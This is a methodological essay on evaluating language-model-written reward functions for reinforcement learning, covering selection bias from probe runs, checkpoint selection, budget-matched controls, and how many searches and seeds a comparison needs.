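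The size of the problem depends on the task. Wang and colleagues estimate that the choice of reward accounts for 96% of the variance in final scores on DoorKey-8×8 but 7% on Hopper, with wide margins of error. If the same shares held for probes, luck would account for very little of a winner's lead on DoorKey-8×8 and nearly all of it on Hopper.

The inflation from selection also depends on how the search chooses a reward. In the DoorKey-8×8 example, the reward used for the final run had no probe score, so it could not have been chosen for a lucky one. The 99% is a new measurement, and the only problem with its curve is the shifted origin. Wang and colleagues also ran a best-of-3 condition, which probes three independently written rewards for 500 episodes each and trains on the one with the best result. The model applies directly to that condition, with N = 3.

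### Keeping the reward or keeping the policy

Luck in training is a source of error when the search is meant to find a good reward, but not when it only has to produce a good policy. A policy that trained well by chance will still be good after the search ends, so someone who needs one working controller can keep it. That luck is not evidence about the reward, because the next agent trained on it will have a different seed and may not do as well.

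Testing adds a second kind of noise, which misleads in both cases. A policy that succeeds in 80% of all possible episodes won't always succeed in exactly eight of ten test episodes. The standard deviation of its measured success rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 13 percentage points, with ten test episodes and 4 points with 100. Luck in testing doesn't improve the policy, so a search that returns a policy should test its winner again on new episodes, and a search that returns a reward should train with that reward again on new seeds.

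### What retraining repairs

Ma and colleagues retrain after selection, training five new policies on each method's final reward in independent PPO runs. The luck that helped a reward get selected doesn't affect these runs, so their average is an unbiased estimate of the reward's quality, apart from any bias in how each run is scored. In the example with 80 candidates, retraining would lower the reported result from 84% to about 67%, which is still well above the average candidate.

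Retraining the policy doesn't change the design budget, and the new learning curve still starts at zero interaction, omitting the 80 trainings used to design the reward. A paper can therefore report an unbiased final score next to a learning curve that leaves out almost all the interaction.

Retraining also can't recover a better reward that the search passed over. With noise-free scores, the best of 80 candidates in the example would have an expected quality of 74%. Noise reduces this to 67% because the search sometimes selects a worse reward that got a lucky score. The retrained score correctly reflects this loss.

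The bias can return if researchers select again after retraining. Suppose five searches produce five equally good rewards, and researchers score each one by averaging five new runs. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, each average has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, and the highest of the five will be about 5 points too high on average. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the average across all five rewards, or by retraining with the winning reward and reporting only the new scores.

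New seeds test the reward under the same learning algorithm and settings. Ma and colleagues point out that a reward may perform very differently with the same algorithm when its settings change. Part of a reward's success can therefore come from the settings under which it was selected, and new seeds won't reveal this.

### Reporting the best checkpoint

Selection can also happen within a single run. During training, researchers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and test each one. For every final run, Ma and colleagues take the highest task score among ten checkpoints saved at regular intervals, and average these scores over the five runs. Retraining removes the luck of being the best of 80 candidates, but each new score is still the best of ten checkpoints.

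Suppose that a policy stops improving early and has an 80% chance of success in each episode at all ten checkpoints. If each checkpoint is tested on ten episodes, the chance of a perfect score at any one checkpoint is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. The chance of a perfect score at one or more of the ten checkpoints is 68%, and the highest of the ten scores averages about 97%. The problem is smaller in experiments with more test episodes, and for policies that are still improving, since the last checkpoint may then be the best.

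Performance can also really change between checkpoints, because PPO keeps updating the policy and an update can make it worse. In that case, the checkpoint with the highest score is a better policy, and anyone who has saved it can use it. Choosing a checkpoint this way is reasonable as long as the task score is available when choosing. The maximum score then measures what a user could get by testing ten checkpoints, not how well training usually ends.

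Ma and colleagues use the same number of checkpoints for every method, so no method gets more chances than another, but the comparison is fair only if the scores also fluctuate equally. Suppose agents trained on one reward score around 70%, with a standard deviation of 2 points between checkpoints, and agents trained on another score around 65%, with a standard deviation of 10. The expected maximum of ten independent normal draws is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of ten checkpoints is expected to score about 73% for the first reward and 80% for the second, even though the second has the lower mean. Scores from neighboring checkpoints are usually correlated, which makes the effect smaller.

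Time-to-threshold measures have a similar weakness. An agent whose success rate fluctuates around 75% will eventually reach 80% by chance, and a chart of first crossings counts that as success.

A reported score can also be a maximum of other maxima. In an experiment on how to allocate a fixed number of candidates, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* scores each candidate by its best task success over the training checkpoints, and each search by its best candidate so far. With up to 20 checkpoints per run and 80 candidates, the search's score is the maximum of up to 1,600 test results. All the allocations use the same scoring rule, so taking maxima affects their ranking less than their scores.

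The same benchmark also tests a way of selecting the checkpoint without using the task score. The rule picks the checkpoint with the highest return under the candidate's own reward, then reports that checkpoint's task score. It was one of four design choices, out of 30 tested, that clearly helped. The rule doesn't search the task scores for a high value, but luck can still inflate the reported score somewhat if the return and the task score come from the same test episodes.

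The cleanest procedure is to choose a checkpoint on one set of episodes and score it on another. It is simpler to fix the scoring point in advance, as Wang and colleagues do by scoring the last hundred training episodes. Checkpoint selection is impossible on the benchmark's assistive-robot tasks, because each training run is a single compiled program and the policy is tested only at the end.

### What a post-selection curve is good for

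A post-selection curve shows how fast agents learn from a reward that has already been chosen. This is the relevant measure for someone who has the reward and wants to train another agent, because they don't need to repeat the search. It is also useful to designers. If two rewards lead to the same final score but one takes three times as long, the slower one may give too little guidance early in training.

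For this purpose, the curve should come from new training seeds, with the same learning algorithm and settings for every reward in the plot. The caption should give the design budget or at least state that the curve excludes it. Wang and colleagues' chart meets the last requirement, and in separate experiments they give other conditions the same total number of episodes as the search. The chart supports the claim that agents learned faster from the refined reward than from the hand-crafted one, but not the claim that refining a reward is a faster way to get a trained agent.

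### Plots that include the search

The simplest correction is to start each curve at its design budget. The curve for a full MiniGrid search would then start at 1,500 episodes, with the probes marked on the axis to its left. If some searches stop early, the researcher has to shift each curve by its own design budget before averaging them. The curve for a hand-crafted reward with no record of its tuning can start at zero, with a note that zero is a lower bound on its design budget.

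Shifted curves still leave out the policies the search trained along the way. A best-so-far plot includes them. Its horizontal axis shows total interaction, and its vertical axis shows the score of the policy the user would have if the search stopped at that point. For the DoorKey-8×8 example, the plot would reach 29% by 500 episodes, 67% by 1,000 and 78% by 1,500. It would then stay at 78% until the new policy scored higher than the old one, and end at 99% after 4,500.

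A learning curve should show the score of the policy that the method would choose at each point, which isn't always the best one in hindsight. Some methods don't use the task score and rely instead on a model that judges images of the agent's behavior. If that model picks a worse policy than before, the curve should fall. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* follows this rule in its main per-task plots, which show the score of the policy that each search would return after each round.

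The benchmark also plots these scores against cumulative environment steps, including those used in the search. CARD, with its single reward per round, finishes with about a tenth of the other methods' steps, so the plot uses a logarithmic axis to make both budgets visible. But this axis compresses the later steps. If a final run follows 40 trainings of the same length, it takes up only about 1% of the width given to a tenfold increase in steps, which is too narrow to show the curve's shape.

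Both kinds of plot show searches of one particular size. To see what a smaller search would have achieved, a researcher can plot the expected best score against the budget. Dodge and colleagues (2019) proposed this for reporting machine learning results in *Show Your Work*. From the scores of N trained models, they estimate the expected best score among n models, for every n from 1 to N. The curves can cross, so which model is best depends on how many training runs the user can do. The method can also estimate the budget behind a published result. In one case they found that the baselines had received too small a budget, and in another that the result had taken about 18 days on one graphics processor, which the original publication had not reported.

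Let F̂(v) be the share of observed scores that are no higher than v. If each new model's score is a random draw from the observed ones, the chance that the best of n new scores is no higher than v is F̂(v)ⁿ, and the expected maximum follows from that. Suppose four rewards scored 20%, 40%, 60% and 90%. For n = 2, the expected best score is 67%.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this estimator is biased and found that it tends to underestimate. This happens because the formula allows the same reward to be drawn twice, and the repeat cannot raise the maximum. The unbiased alternative averages the maximum over all sets of n different rewards. In the example, the six possible pairs have maxima of 40% once, 60% twice and 90% three times, which gives an average of 72%.

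The method assumes independent draws, which is reasonable when a language model writes a single batch of rewards without feedback. In an iterative search, later rewards depend on earlier ones, so the method has to treat each complete search as one draw. Five Eureka searches then give a curve with five points, spaced 80 trainings apart.

Luck also inflates the expected maximum, as it does any other winning score. To remove this effect, the researcher can train on every candidate twice, choose the winner of each set by its first score, and plot its second score against the total budget, n·N_p + N_f. In the example with equal quality and noise, and with probes as long as the final run, this plot would show 56% at 4 training runs, 62.5% at 17 and 67% at 81. Plotting the winning probe scores instead would give 62%, 75% and 84%.

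## Controls that receive the same total budget

A budget-matched control gives a simpler method the same total budget and measures its task score. If a curve leaves out 1,500 episodes, a caption can disclose the omission, but only a control can show what another method would have done with those episodes. Wang and colleagues ran several such controls on a small search. Some favor the search, and one reverses its result.

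### The study and its conditions

The study trains PPO agents on 13 tasks: nine MiniGrid puzzles and four simulated robot tasks, two that involve reaching for a target and two that involve running or hopping. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, writes each reward as a Python function. The function receives the agent's observation and action, the original reward, and readable facts such as the agent's position, the object it carries and a short description of the latest event. It can also store information until the episode ends, which lets it limit a bonus to once per episode.

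In the condition called refinement here, a program checks each probe run with simple rules. If the mean reward is above 0.5 while the success rate is below 20%, it warns that the agent may be collecting bonuses without finishing the task. If the mean reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, it warns that the bonuses may be too weak. Another rule checks for stalled learning but requires more than 1,000 probe episodes, so it never applies to the standard probes of 500. The language model then receives its previous code, the probe results, any warnings and a fixed list of common mistakes, and revises the reward. The final run uses the latest version.

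The main comparison also includes agents trained on the original reward, a one-shot reward from a single model call, or a hand-crafted reward, and agents trained with a general-purpose exploration bonus. Most conditions have ten seeds. When a language model writes the reward, each seed has its own reward function, so ten seeds of refinement are ten separate searches, each followed by one final run.

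Refinement differs from the one-shot condition in four ways. It uses up to 1,500 more episodes, gives the model up to three more attempts at writing a reward, includes the list of common mistakes in the prompt, and provides feedback from the probes. Any of these could explain why refinement leads by 55.5 percentage points on KeyCorridor. The table gives mean success rates for these conditions and for controls that remove or equalize some of the differences.

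| Condition | Total episodes | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 3,000 | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Original reward, longer run | 4,500 | 4.7% | 12.9% |
| One-shot reward | 3,000 | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| One-shot reward, longer run | 4,500 | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Best of three one-shot rewards | 4,500 | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revision with probe results only | up to 4,500 | 68.6% | 11.5% |
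| Revision with probe results and list of mistakes | up to 4,500 | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Refinement | up to 4,500 | 97.6% | 86.7% |

### Longer training on the original reward

The simplest control does no search and adds the 1,500 episodes to a run with the task's original reward, keeping the learning algorithm and its settings the same. If agents trained this way had performed as well as those trained with refinement, the search would have been unnecessary.

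With rewards so rare, 50% more episodes made little difference. The extra episodes added 2.4 points on DoorKey-8×8 and 1.2 on KeyCorridor, which left refinement ahead by 92.9 and 73.8 points. On UnlockPickup, where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a box, success rose from 0.1% to 0.3%, compared with 24.3% for refinement.

The final policies in the refinement condition also trained for only 3,000 episodes, because the search discards its probe policies. Longer training therefore can't explain why they did better. The control measures how much the search episodes help when put to their most obvious alternative use, and on these puzzles they helped very little.

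The result applies to a total of 4,500 episodes. The rise from 2.3% to 4.7% on DoorKey could be noise or the start of slow learning, and agents might solve the puzzle with the original reward in a run ten times as long.

### The Hopper reversal

On Hopper, the same control reversed the ranking. Agents trained on the original reward for 1,000 episodes had a mean return of 453, compared with 525 for agents trained on rewards from the refinement loop. When Wang and colleagues trained agents on the original reward for 1,600 episodes, the search's total budget, the mean return rose to 882.

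The loop was also working badly on this task. Hopper has no defined point of success, so the program always recorded a success rate of zero, while the returns were far above the 0.5 threshold. After every probe, the program therefore warned the language model that the agent was exploiting the reward, and the model removed useful parts of the reward. Wang and colleagues replaced this rule with one that compares the first and second halves of the probe and reports whether the return fell or stayed flat. The false warnings stopped, but the return averaged 472 over six seeds, slightly lower than before. Each seed had a final run of 1,000 episodes.

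Hopper agents improve a lot with more training because the original reward gives them useful information at every step, and these runs ended early in learning. The robot earns one point for each step it stays upright, plus more for moving forward. If the forward reward outweighs the penalty for effort, an average return of 453 implies episodes of fewer than about 450 steps, so a run of 1,000 such episodes takes less than half a million steps. CleanRL, a library of reinforcement-learning programs, runs its reference PPO agent on this task for a million steps, and SLM Lab's *Continuous Benchmark* uses 4 to 10 million for tasks of this type.

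The reversal shows that 600 episodes of extra training were more useful than this search for someone who needed one Hopper policy. It doesn't show that the refined rewards were worse than the original. After final runs of equal length, the two kinds of refinement scored 525 and 472 and the original reward scored 453, with standard deviations of more than 100 points between seeds.

Comparing the rewards themselves over longer training would require another condition, in which agents train on the refined reward for 1,600 episodes. If they also reached about 880, the refined reward would be no better than the original, and the search would have been of no benefit. If they reached 1,200, the search could still be worthwhile for someone who plans a longer run or wants to train several agents.

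The control's lead may also come partly from extra steps, because Wang and colleagues matched the budgets by number of episodes, and the control's added episodes were probably much longer than the probe episodes.

### Longer training on a one-shot reward

Another control uses the one-shot reward, the first one the language model writes, for all 4,500 episodes. This tests whether that reward is good enough without refinement when given more training time, which a comparison with longer training on the original reward cannot test.

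On DoorKey-8×8 the longer run made no difference. The standard deviation between one-shot runs was 47 points, close to the 52 points that ten runs with the same average would have if each ended at either 0% or 100%. So most of these rewards either worked almost perfectly or hardly at all. Training past episode 3,000 doesn't fix a bad reward, such as one that gives an agent more for walking in circles than for reaching the goal.

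On KeyCorridor, the extra episodes raised success with one-shot rewards from 31.2% to 54.8%. This reduced refinement's lead from 55.5 points to 31.9, so more than two-fifths of its apparent advantage came from training the one-shot agents for fewer episodes. With the original reward, the same extra episodes added only 1.2 points. Some of the one-shot rewards evidently led agents toward a solution, but too slowly for them to reach it within 3,000 episodes.

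Refinement's remaining 31.9-point lead on KeyCorridor is uncertain because its results varied when Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment. In reruns with the standard settings and three to five seeds each, its average success rate ranged from 35% to 71%, well below the 86.7% in the main experiment. The 54.8% for longer one-shot training falls in the middle of that range. In one pair of reruns, removing the text descriptions of events raised refinement's success rate from 55.2% to 86.8%, a change about the same size as the lead.

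### Spending the probes on selection

A search also gets several chances to find a good reward. Wang and colleagues' best-of-3 condition measures how much this alone helps. It uses 4,500 episodes, the same number as a full refinement search, but the model never revises a reward.

Selection worked nearly as well as refinement on DoorKey-8×8, with 92.3% success against 97.6%. On UnlockPickup, both averaged 24.3%, up from 15.8% for a single one-shot reward. On KeyCorridor, selection reached 60.1%, 26.6 points behind refinement, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −2.6 to 54.8 points. The results from ten seeds don't establish that refinement was better on any of the three tasks.

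A simple calculation gives almost exactly the DoorKey result. Suppose that 58% of one-shot rewards work perfectly, the rest fail completely, and a probe always identifies a good one. The chance that at least one of three is good is then

1 − 0.42³ ≈ 0.93.

The match with the measured 92.3% is partly luck, because the standard error of the 58% figure is about 15 points. But the calculation shows that when rewards either work or fail, selection helps so much because three drafts rarely all fail. For KeyCorridor, where the average is 31%, the same calculation gives 67%, the most that perfect selection among three rewards could achieve. The measured result was somewhat lower.

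On DoorKey, using the extra episodes for selection also worked better than using them for a longer one-shot run, which reached only 57.9%. On KeyCorridor the two were close, at 60.1% and 54.8%.

Another control, a small population search, combines selection with revision. The language model writes two rewards, the program probes both and keeps the better one, and the model writes two revisions of it based only on the probe results. The program then probes the revisions and uses the best reward in the final run. Each of the four probes lasts 375 episodes. Including the final run, the search uses four model calls and 4,500 episodes, the same maximum as refinement.

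In this comparison, both searches used a fuller prompt that documents every action and observation and warns against common mistakes. The population search averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, while refinement averaged 94.6% and 46.5%. The confidence intervals for both differences include zero, so either method could be better. But the results don't support the idea that the specific warnings make refinement better than an ordinary search of the same size.

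In an early control of this kind, in 2023, Ma and colleagues compared the first two rounds of Eureka, which produced 16 rewards each, to a single batch of 32 rewards that the model wrote without feedback. The single batch did worse on both sets of tasks, and they concluded that revising rewards was indispensable to Eureka's final performance. The comparison was fair for two rounds, but a full Eureka search has five, so its control would need a batch of 80.

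In a related field, simple sampling has performed well with newer models. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested methods in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve a score. On nine mathematical problems, they gave each method a budget of $20 for model calls. Drawing independent programs and keeping the best (best-of-N) matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, a much more complex evolutionary system, on four problems. A method that showed the model a random selection of earlier working programs matched or beat it on six. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so these counts could easily change. The programs don't train agents, but the comparison has the same form and is a good reason to include best-of-N in any test of a reward search.

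### The same probes with less feedback

The remaining controls change the information that the language model receives. In the metrics-only control, the refinement loop runs as usual, with the same limit of 4,500 episodes, but the model is given only its previous code, the numerical results, and a request to write something better. If refinement worked only because the model had more attempts, this control should do about as well as the usual loop.

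It did much worse, with success falling to 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8, 11.5% on KeyCorridor and 6.8% on UnlockPickup. The last two results are lower than those for a single one-shot reward, so revising with so little guidance may have made some rewards worse. The loop can't recover from a bad revision. Unless a probe reaches 95% success, the loop trains on the latest version even if an earlier one did better. Best-of-3 used the same number of episodes and reached 60.1% on KeyCorridor.

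The metrics-only control removes both the warnings about the current reward and the fixed list of mistakes. To separate their effects, Wang and colleagues ran another version that kept the list and the metrics but left out the warnings. It reached 87.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 70.7% on KeyCorridor, so most of the benefit remained without the warnings.

The warnings may still help, but the evidence is weak. Refinement's ten-point lead over the version without them on DoorKey comes almost entirely from one seed, which ended at 1% success without the warnings and 100% with them. If that run had also reached 100%, the version without warnings would have averaged 97.5%, almost exactly refinement's result. On KeyCorridor, the lead was 16 points, with a confidence interval from −13.6 to 46.7. Some warnings may do harm. In a test with three seeds, turning off the rule that detects high reward with low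 success raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%.

The short list given to the model contains human advice about reward design, some of it specific to MiniGrid. The advice is to avoid bonuses on every step and to reward progress based on the agent's position. The list also includes a warning that a bonus of 0.1 may be too small and the meanings of two actions (0 is turn left, 2 is move forward). If the experimenters learned this from earlier training runs, those runs should count toward the method's development budget.

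Ma and colleagues had also tested Eureka with less feedback. When its model received only the task scores during training, without the values of the reward's components, average normalized performance fell by 28.6% on one of their two sets of tasks. Both versions trained on the same number of candidates, so extra interaction can't explain the drop.

### The same prompt with unequal episodes

Because the list of mistakes matters so much, the prompt for a one-shot reward should include it too. Otherwise, a method with a better prompt can be mistaken for a better search method. Gideoni and colleagues show how much the prompt can change a comparison, using ShinkaEvolve to pack circles into a square. When the prompt included expert hints on how to pack the circles, all three runs found the best previously published ShinkaEvolve result. With a minimal prompt and the same settings, one of three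 runs did.

Wang and colleagues tested this with the fuller prompt. For each seed, the one-shot and refinement conditions start from the same reward function and receive the same static advice, but only the refinement condition then probes and revises the function. The researchers repeated the comparison with two larger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Model and task | One-shot | Refinement | Difference (95% interval) |
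|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5, KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5, DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5, KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

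With the better prompt, Haiku's one-shot success rose by about 21 points on each task, without any extra interaction. Refinement's lead shrank accordingly and disappeared on KeyCorridor. None of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The clearest difference was for Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, where refinement improved four of ten runs and tied in the other six.

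The comparison matches the number of prompts but apparently not the number of episodes. Wang and colleagues don't mention longer one-shot runs for this experiment, so the one-shot agents presumably trained for the standard 3,000 episodes, while refinement could use 4,500. This may not matter much on DoorKey, where extra training did not help one-shot rewards in the main experiment. On KeyCorridor, however, extra training added 23.6 points, more than any difference in the table. The gains of about 15 points for Opus 5 and DeepSeek could therefore shrink or disappear if the one-shot agents also trained for 4,500 episodes.

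A one-shot run with the fuller prompt and the full 4,500 episodes would test whether probing and revising help when both conditions have the same advice and budget. None of the other controls tests this.

### What the grid-world results still support

There is strong evidence that a good shaped reward was worth 1,500 episodes on DoorKey-8×8. With the same total budget, agents succeeded more than 90% of the time after either refinement or selection, and less than 5% of the time with the original reward. The evidence that revising a reward works better than choosing among several is much weaker, and the population search gives some reason to doubt that it does. With a strong model and a good prompt, there was little room for improvement because DeepSeek's first reward already led to 99.5% success.

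Shaped rewards clearly helped on KeyCorridor too, since agents trained longer on the original reward reached only 12.9%. The evidence for selection and refinement is weaker there. Training longer on a single one-shot reward did about as well as selecting among three, and refinement's advantage over both depends on a result that varied widely when repeated.

On some puzzles, a budget-matched control was unnecessary because refinement did worse than the original reward despite using more episodes. On LavaGap, where agents must cross a room containing lava, they succeeded in 64.4% of episodes with the original reward and 54.4% with refinement. On FourRooms, a navigation task without intermediate steps, the success rates were 27.2% and 23.3%, respectively.

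### Choosing controls before an experiment

The choice of control depends on the claim. To show that a search produces a better policy than training without one, a researcher has to give the whole budget to a run without a search. To show that feedback improves a search, they need another search with the same number of probes but different feedback. Comparing two searches can't show that either is better than training without a search. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares search methods with equal training budgets, and Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, give all the search methods they test the same number of candidate evaluations. Both designs can rank searches, but on Hopper the best search could still produce a worse policy than a longer run without a search.

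A researcher can start by listing everything the proposed search has that a simple training run lacks, then choose a control for each item.

| Possible reason for the search's advantage | Control |
|---|---|
| More interaction | Original reward for the whole budget |
| The first reward was good but needed more training | One-shot reward for the whole budget |
| More chances to find a good reward | Best of N, with the same number and length of probes |
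| Better advice in the prompt | One-shot reward with the same prompt, for the whole budget |
| More attempts at revision, whatever the feedback | The same loop with reduced feedback |
| Any reasonable search would do as well | A simpler search with the same calls and interaction |

The details can then be settled in this order:

1. **Set the total.** Use the largest budget that the search can reach, preferably in steps, and record what each search actually uses. If many searches stop early, add a comparison at their average total.

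2. **Run a short pilot with the original reward.** Continue a few seeds past the planned final run. If performance is still rising, as on Hopper, the longer run is an essential control. The experiment should then also include a longer run with the refined reward, to separate the quality of the reward from the length of training.

3. **Give every condition the same help.** This includes the language model, the prompt, the available information about the environment and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a baseline as an experimental control that needs tuning with comparable care, and recommends stating the tuning budget. Thirty tuning runs for the new method and default settings for the control would make the comparison unfair even if the final totals were equal.

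4. **Choose the main comparisons before seeing the results.** They should include the controls most likely to beat the method. Wang and colleagues designated 12 comparisons for their main statistical tests, including refinement against longer training on the original reward. Longer training on the one-shot reward, which reduced the KeyCorridor lead far more, was not among them.

5. **Try larger budgets for the simple method.** *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines for research on automated algorithm design, suggests comparing a tuning method with random search at two, four or ten times the budget. For reward design, this would show how many independent drafts it takes to match a search. If best-of-12 equals a search with three probes, the search saves nine probes, which is easier to interpret than a difference in success rates.

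These controls don't all need separate runs. A run of 4,500 episodes on the original reward also gives the score at 3,000, if the settings don't depend on the planned length. CleanRL's Hopper configuration doesn't meet this condition because it gradually lowers the learning rate during training, so the first part of a long run isn't equivalent to a complete short run.

If the budget allows only one control, the pilot can help choose it. When agents are still improving steadily on the original reward, a longer run is the most informative control. If they rarely receive any reward, almost any usable shaped reward will beat the original, so best-of-N with the same prompt is a harder test for the search than a longer run.

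## How many searches and seeds a comparison needs

Even with the right control, researchers can only detect a difference that is large enough to distinguish from chance variation. In reward design, this variation has two sources. Another run of the same search would probably produce a different reward, and another training run on the same reward would produce a different policy. Researchers who repeat only the training run measure only the second source.

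### Which runs count as repetitions

Patterson and colleagues compare an agent to a laboratory rat and an algorithm to the rat's subspecies, which a researcher can describe only by testing many rats. A reward-design method adds a level in between, because agents trained on the same reward are like rats from one litter. Testing a hundred of these agents gives a precise result for that reward but doesn't show how much results vary between the rewards the method produces.

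What a study needs to repeat therefore depends on its claim. A researcher can show that agents learn better from one reward than from another by training many agents on each. But a researcher who claims that one method finds better rewards than another has to repeat each method's search from the beginning many times, with at least one final run per search.

The same problem arises when researchers tune an algorithm's settings, then evaluate the best setting on many new seeds. Patterson and colleagues warn that the resulting interval is too narrow because it ignores the chance that a second round of tuning would have picked a different setting. Repeating the whole process 100 times solves this, but with 20 settings and 10 runs per setting, it takes 20,000 training runs. They suggest running each setting 10 times, 200 runs in all, and simulating the repetitions by resampling from those results.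 This works for a fixed list of candidates, such as 20 versions of a hand-crafted reward. When a language model writes new candidates in each search, researchers can only measure how much the results vary by running more searches.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) make the same point about machine learning in general in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Strong evidence that one algorithm beats another calls for repeating the whole tuning process, which they say takes a prohibitive amount of computation.

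### Two sources of variance

Let f be the reward function that a method produces, and J the task score of a policy trained on it. Wang and colleagues split the variance of J into two terms:

Var[J] = Var_f(E[J | f]) + E_f(Var[J | f])

E[J | f] is the average score over many training seeds with reward f, so the first term measures how much the rewards differ in quality. Var[J | f] is the variance between training runs on the same reward, and the second term averages it over the rewards the method might produce.

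Call the two terms σ_f² and σ_e². The average over m searches, each followed by k final runs with new seeds, has a variance of

σ_f²/m + σ_e²/(m·k).

Extra final runs reduce only the second part. With a single search, the variance can't fall below σ_f², however many agents the researcher trains.

On DoorKey-8×8, scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points when Wang and colleagues trained one reward with ten seeds, and 47.5 points when they trained ten rewards with one seed. The standard errors are about 0.1 and 15 points, so someone who had only the first result might believe they knew the method's average success rate to within a fraction of a point.

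### Five rewards and five seeds

To estimate the effects of reward and seed together, Wang and colleagues trained an agent on each of the 25 combinations of five rewards written by the language model and five training seeds. They did this for four tasks, including Reacher, in which a simulated arm has to touch a target. The results for each task form a grid in which each row shares a reward and each column shares a seed. If the row averages differ by more than the leftover scatter would produce, the excess measures how much the reward matters. The column averages show the effect of the seed in the same way.

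| Task | Reward (95% interval) | Training seed (95% interval) | Residual (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66 to 100) | 0% (0 to 13) | 4% (0 to 26) |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0 to 90) | 0% (0 to 51) | 50% (6 to 94) |
| Reacher | 19% (0 to 70) | 23% (0 to 100) | 57% (0 to 86) |
| Hopper | 7% (0 to 63) | 30% (0 to 81) | 63% (13 to 93) |

The residual includes interactions, in which a reward works with one seed and fails with another. With one run per combination, the design can't separate these from other noise. The seed and residual shares together correspond to the second term of the formula.

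Only the DoorKey result is clear, since the reward accounts for two-thirds of the variance even at the low end of the interval. The KeyCorridor interval rules out very little. Five rewards are a small sample for estimating a variance. Even with normally distributed scores, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They trained with the reward from seed 42 using ten training seeds, then with ten rewards using training seed 42, and divided the variance from each set of runs by the total variance. On the simulated robots, the share for training seeds was between 124% and 440%.

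Such numbers are possible because the formula averages the training variance over all rewards, while this method used a single reward, whose training variance may be unusually high. Suppose nine rewards out of ten have a training variance of 25, the tenth has 900, and the variance between rewards is 100. The average training variance is then 112.5, so the total is 212.5. Using the tenth reward gives a share of 900/212.5, or 424%, and using any of the others gives 12%. The method also counts interactions twice, once when the seeds vary and once when the rewards vary, so the two shares can add up to more than 100% even without estimation error.

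The variance shares also help to decide how many final runs each search should get. For a design budget D and a final run of length N_f, the average is most precise for a given amount of interaction when

k = √[(D/N_f) · (σ_e²/σ_f²)].

If searches vary in the same proportions as the rewards in the table, one final run per search is enough on DoorKey-8×8, and about three are best on Hopper. If the design budget were 40 times the budget of a final run, one final run per search would still be enough on DoorKey, but about 22 would be best on Hopper.

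### A power calculation

Power is the probability that an experiment detects a difference that really exists. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explained how to use it to choose the number of seeds in reinforcement learning. For two conditions with the same standard deviation σ and a true difference Δ, the number of independent repetitions needed per condition is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² · σ²/Δ².

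For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, so n is about 15.7 · σ²/Δ².

Many conditions on KeyCorridor have a standard deviation of about 40 points. To detect a 15-point difference with 80% power, a researcher would need 15.7 × (40/15)², or about 110, searches per condition. Wang and colleagues used ten, which gives only about a 13% chance of detecting a true 15-point difference. With ten searches per condition, the difference would have to be about 50 points to give 80% power.

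The number of repetitions grows with the square of σ/Δ. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, uses the same formula with a standard deviation of 5 points. It gives 16 seeds per condition to detect a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and about 99 for a 2-point gain. With a standard deviation of 40 points, detecting a 5-point gain would take about 1,000 seeds per condition.

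The σ in the formula has to be the standard deviation between searches. Using the 0.3 points measured for a single reward on DoorKey would make one run per condition look like plenty.

The formula also assumes that averages are roughly normally distributed, which can be false for small samples from a method that either works or fails. Wang and colleagues' one-shot rewards from Claude Opus 5 averaged 91.1% on DoorKey-8×8 with a standard deviation of 28.1, which is consistent with nine perfect runs and one run at 11%. If searches fail 10% of the time, a sample of ten has a 35% chance of containing no failures and so showing perfect success with no variance.

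*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another kind of training. On the hardest task, four of ten runs scored around 0.09 and six around 0.80, although ten runs are weak evidence for two distinct clusters. In a grid of three batches of training data and eight seeds, the training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance. Most of the variance came from the choice of data and from differences between runs that the seed didn't explain.

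Large variance can also make a headline result hard to reproduce. On KeyCorridor, about 20 searches in later reruns of refinement averaged close to 50%. If the reruns are independent, that is nearly three standard errors below the main experiment's result. The main experiment's ten searches may have been unusually lucky, or the experiments may have differed in some other way.

### What pairing can save

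Pairing means giving both conditions the same seed, and where possible the same starting reward, then analyzing the difference within each pair. If a seed produces an easy set of puzzles, both scores rise and the difference is unaffected. With equal standard deviations and a correlation ρ between the paired scores, the variance of the average difference is

2σ²(1 − ρ)/n.

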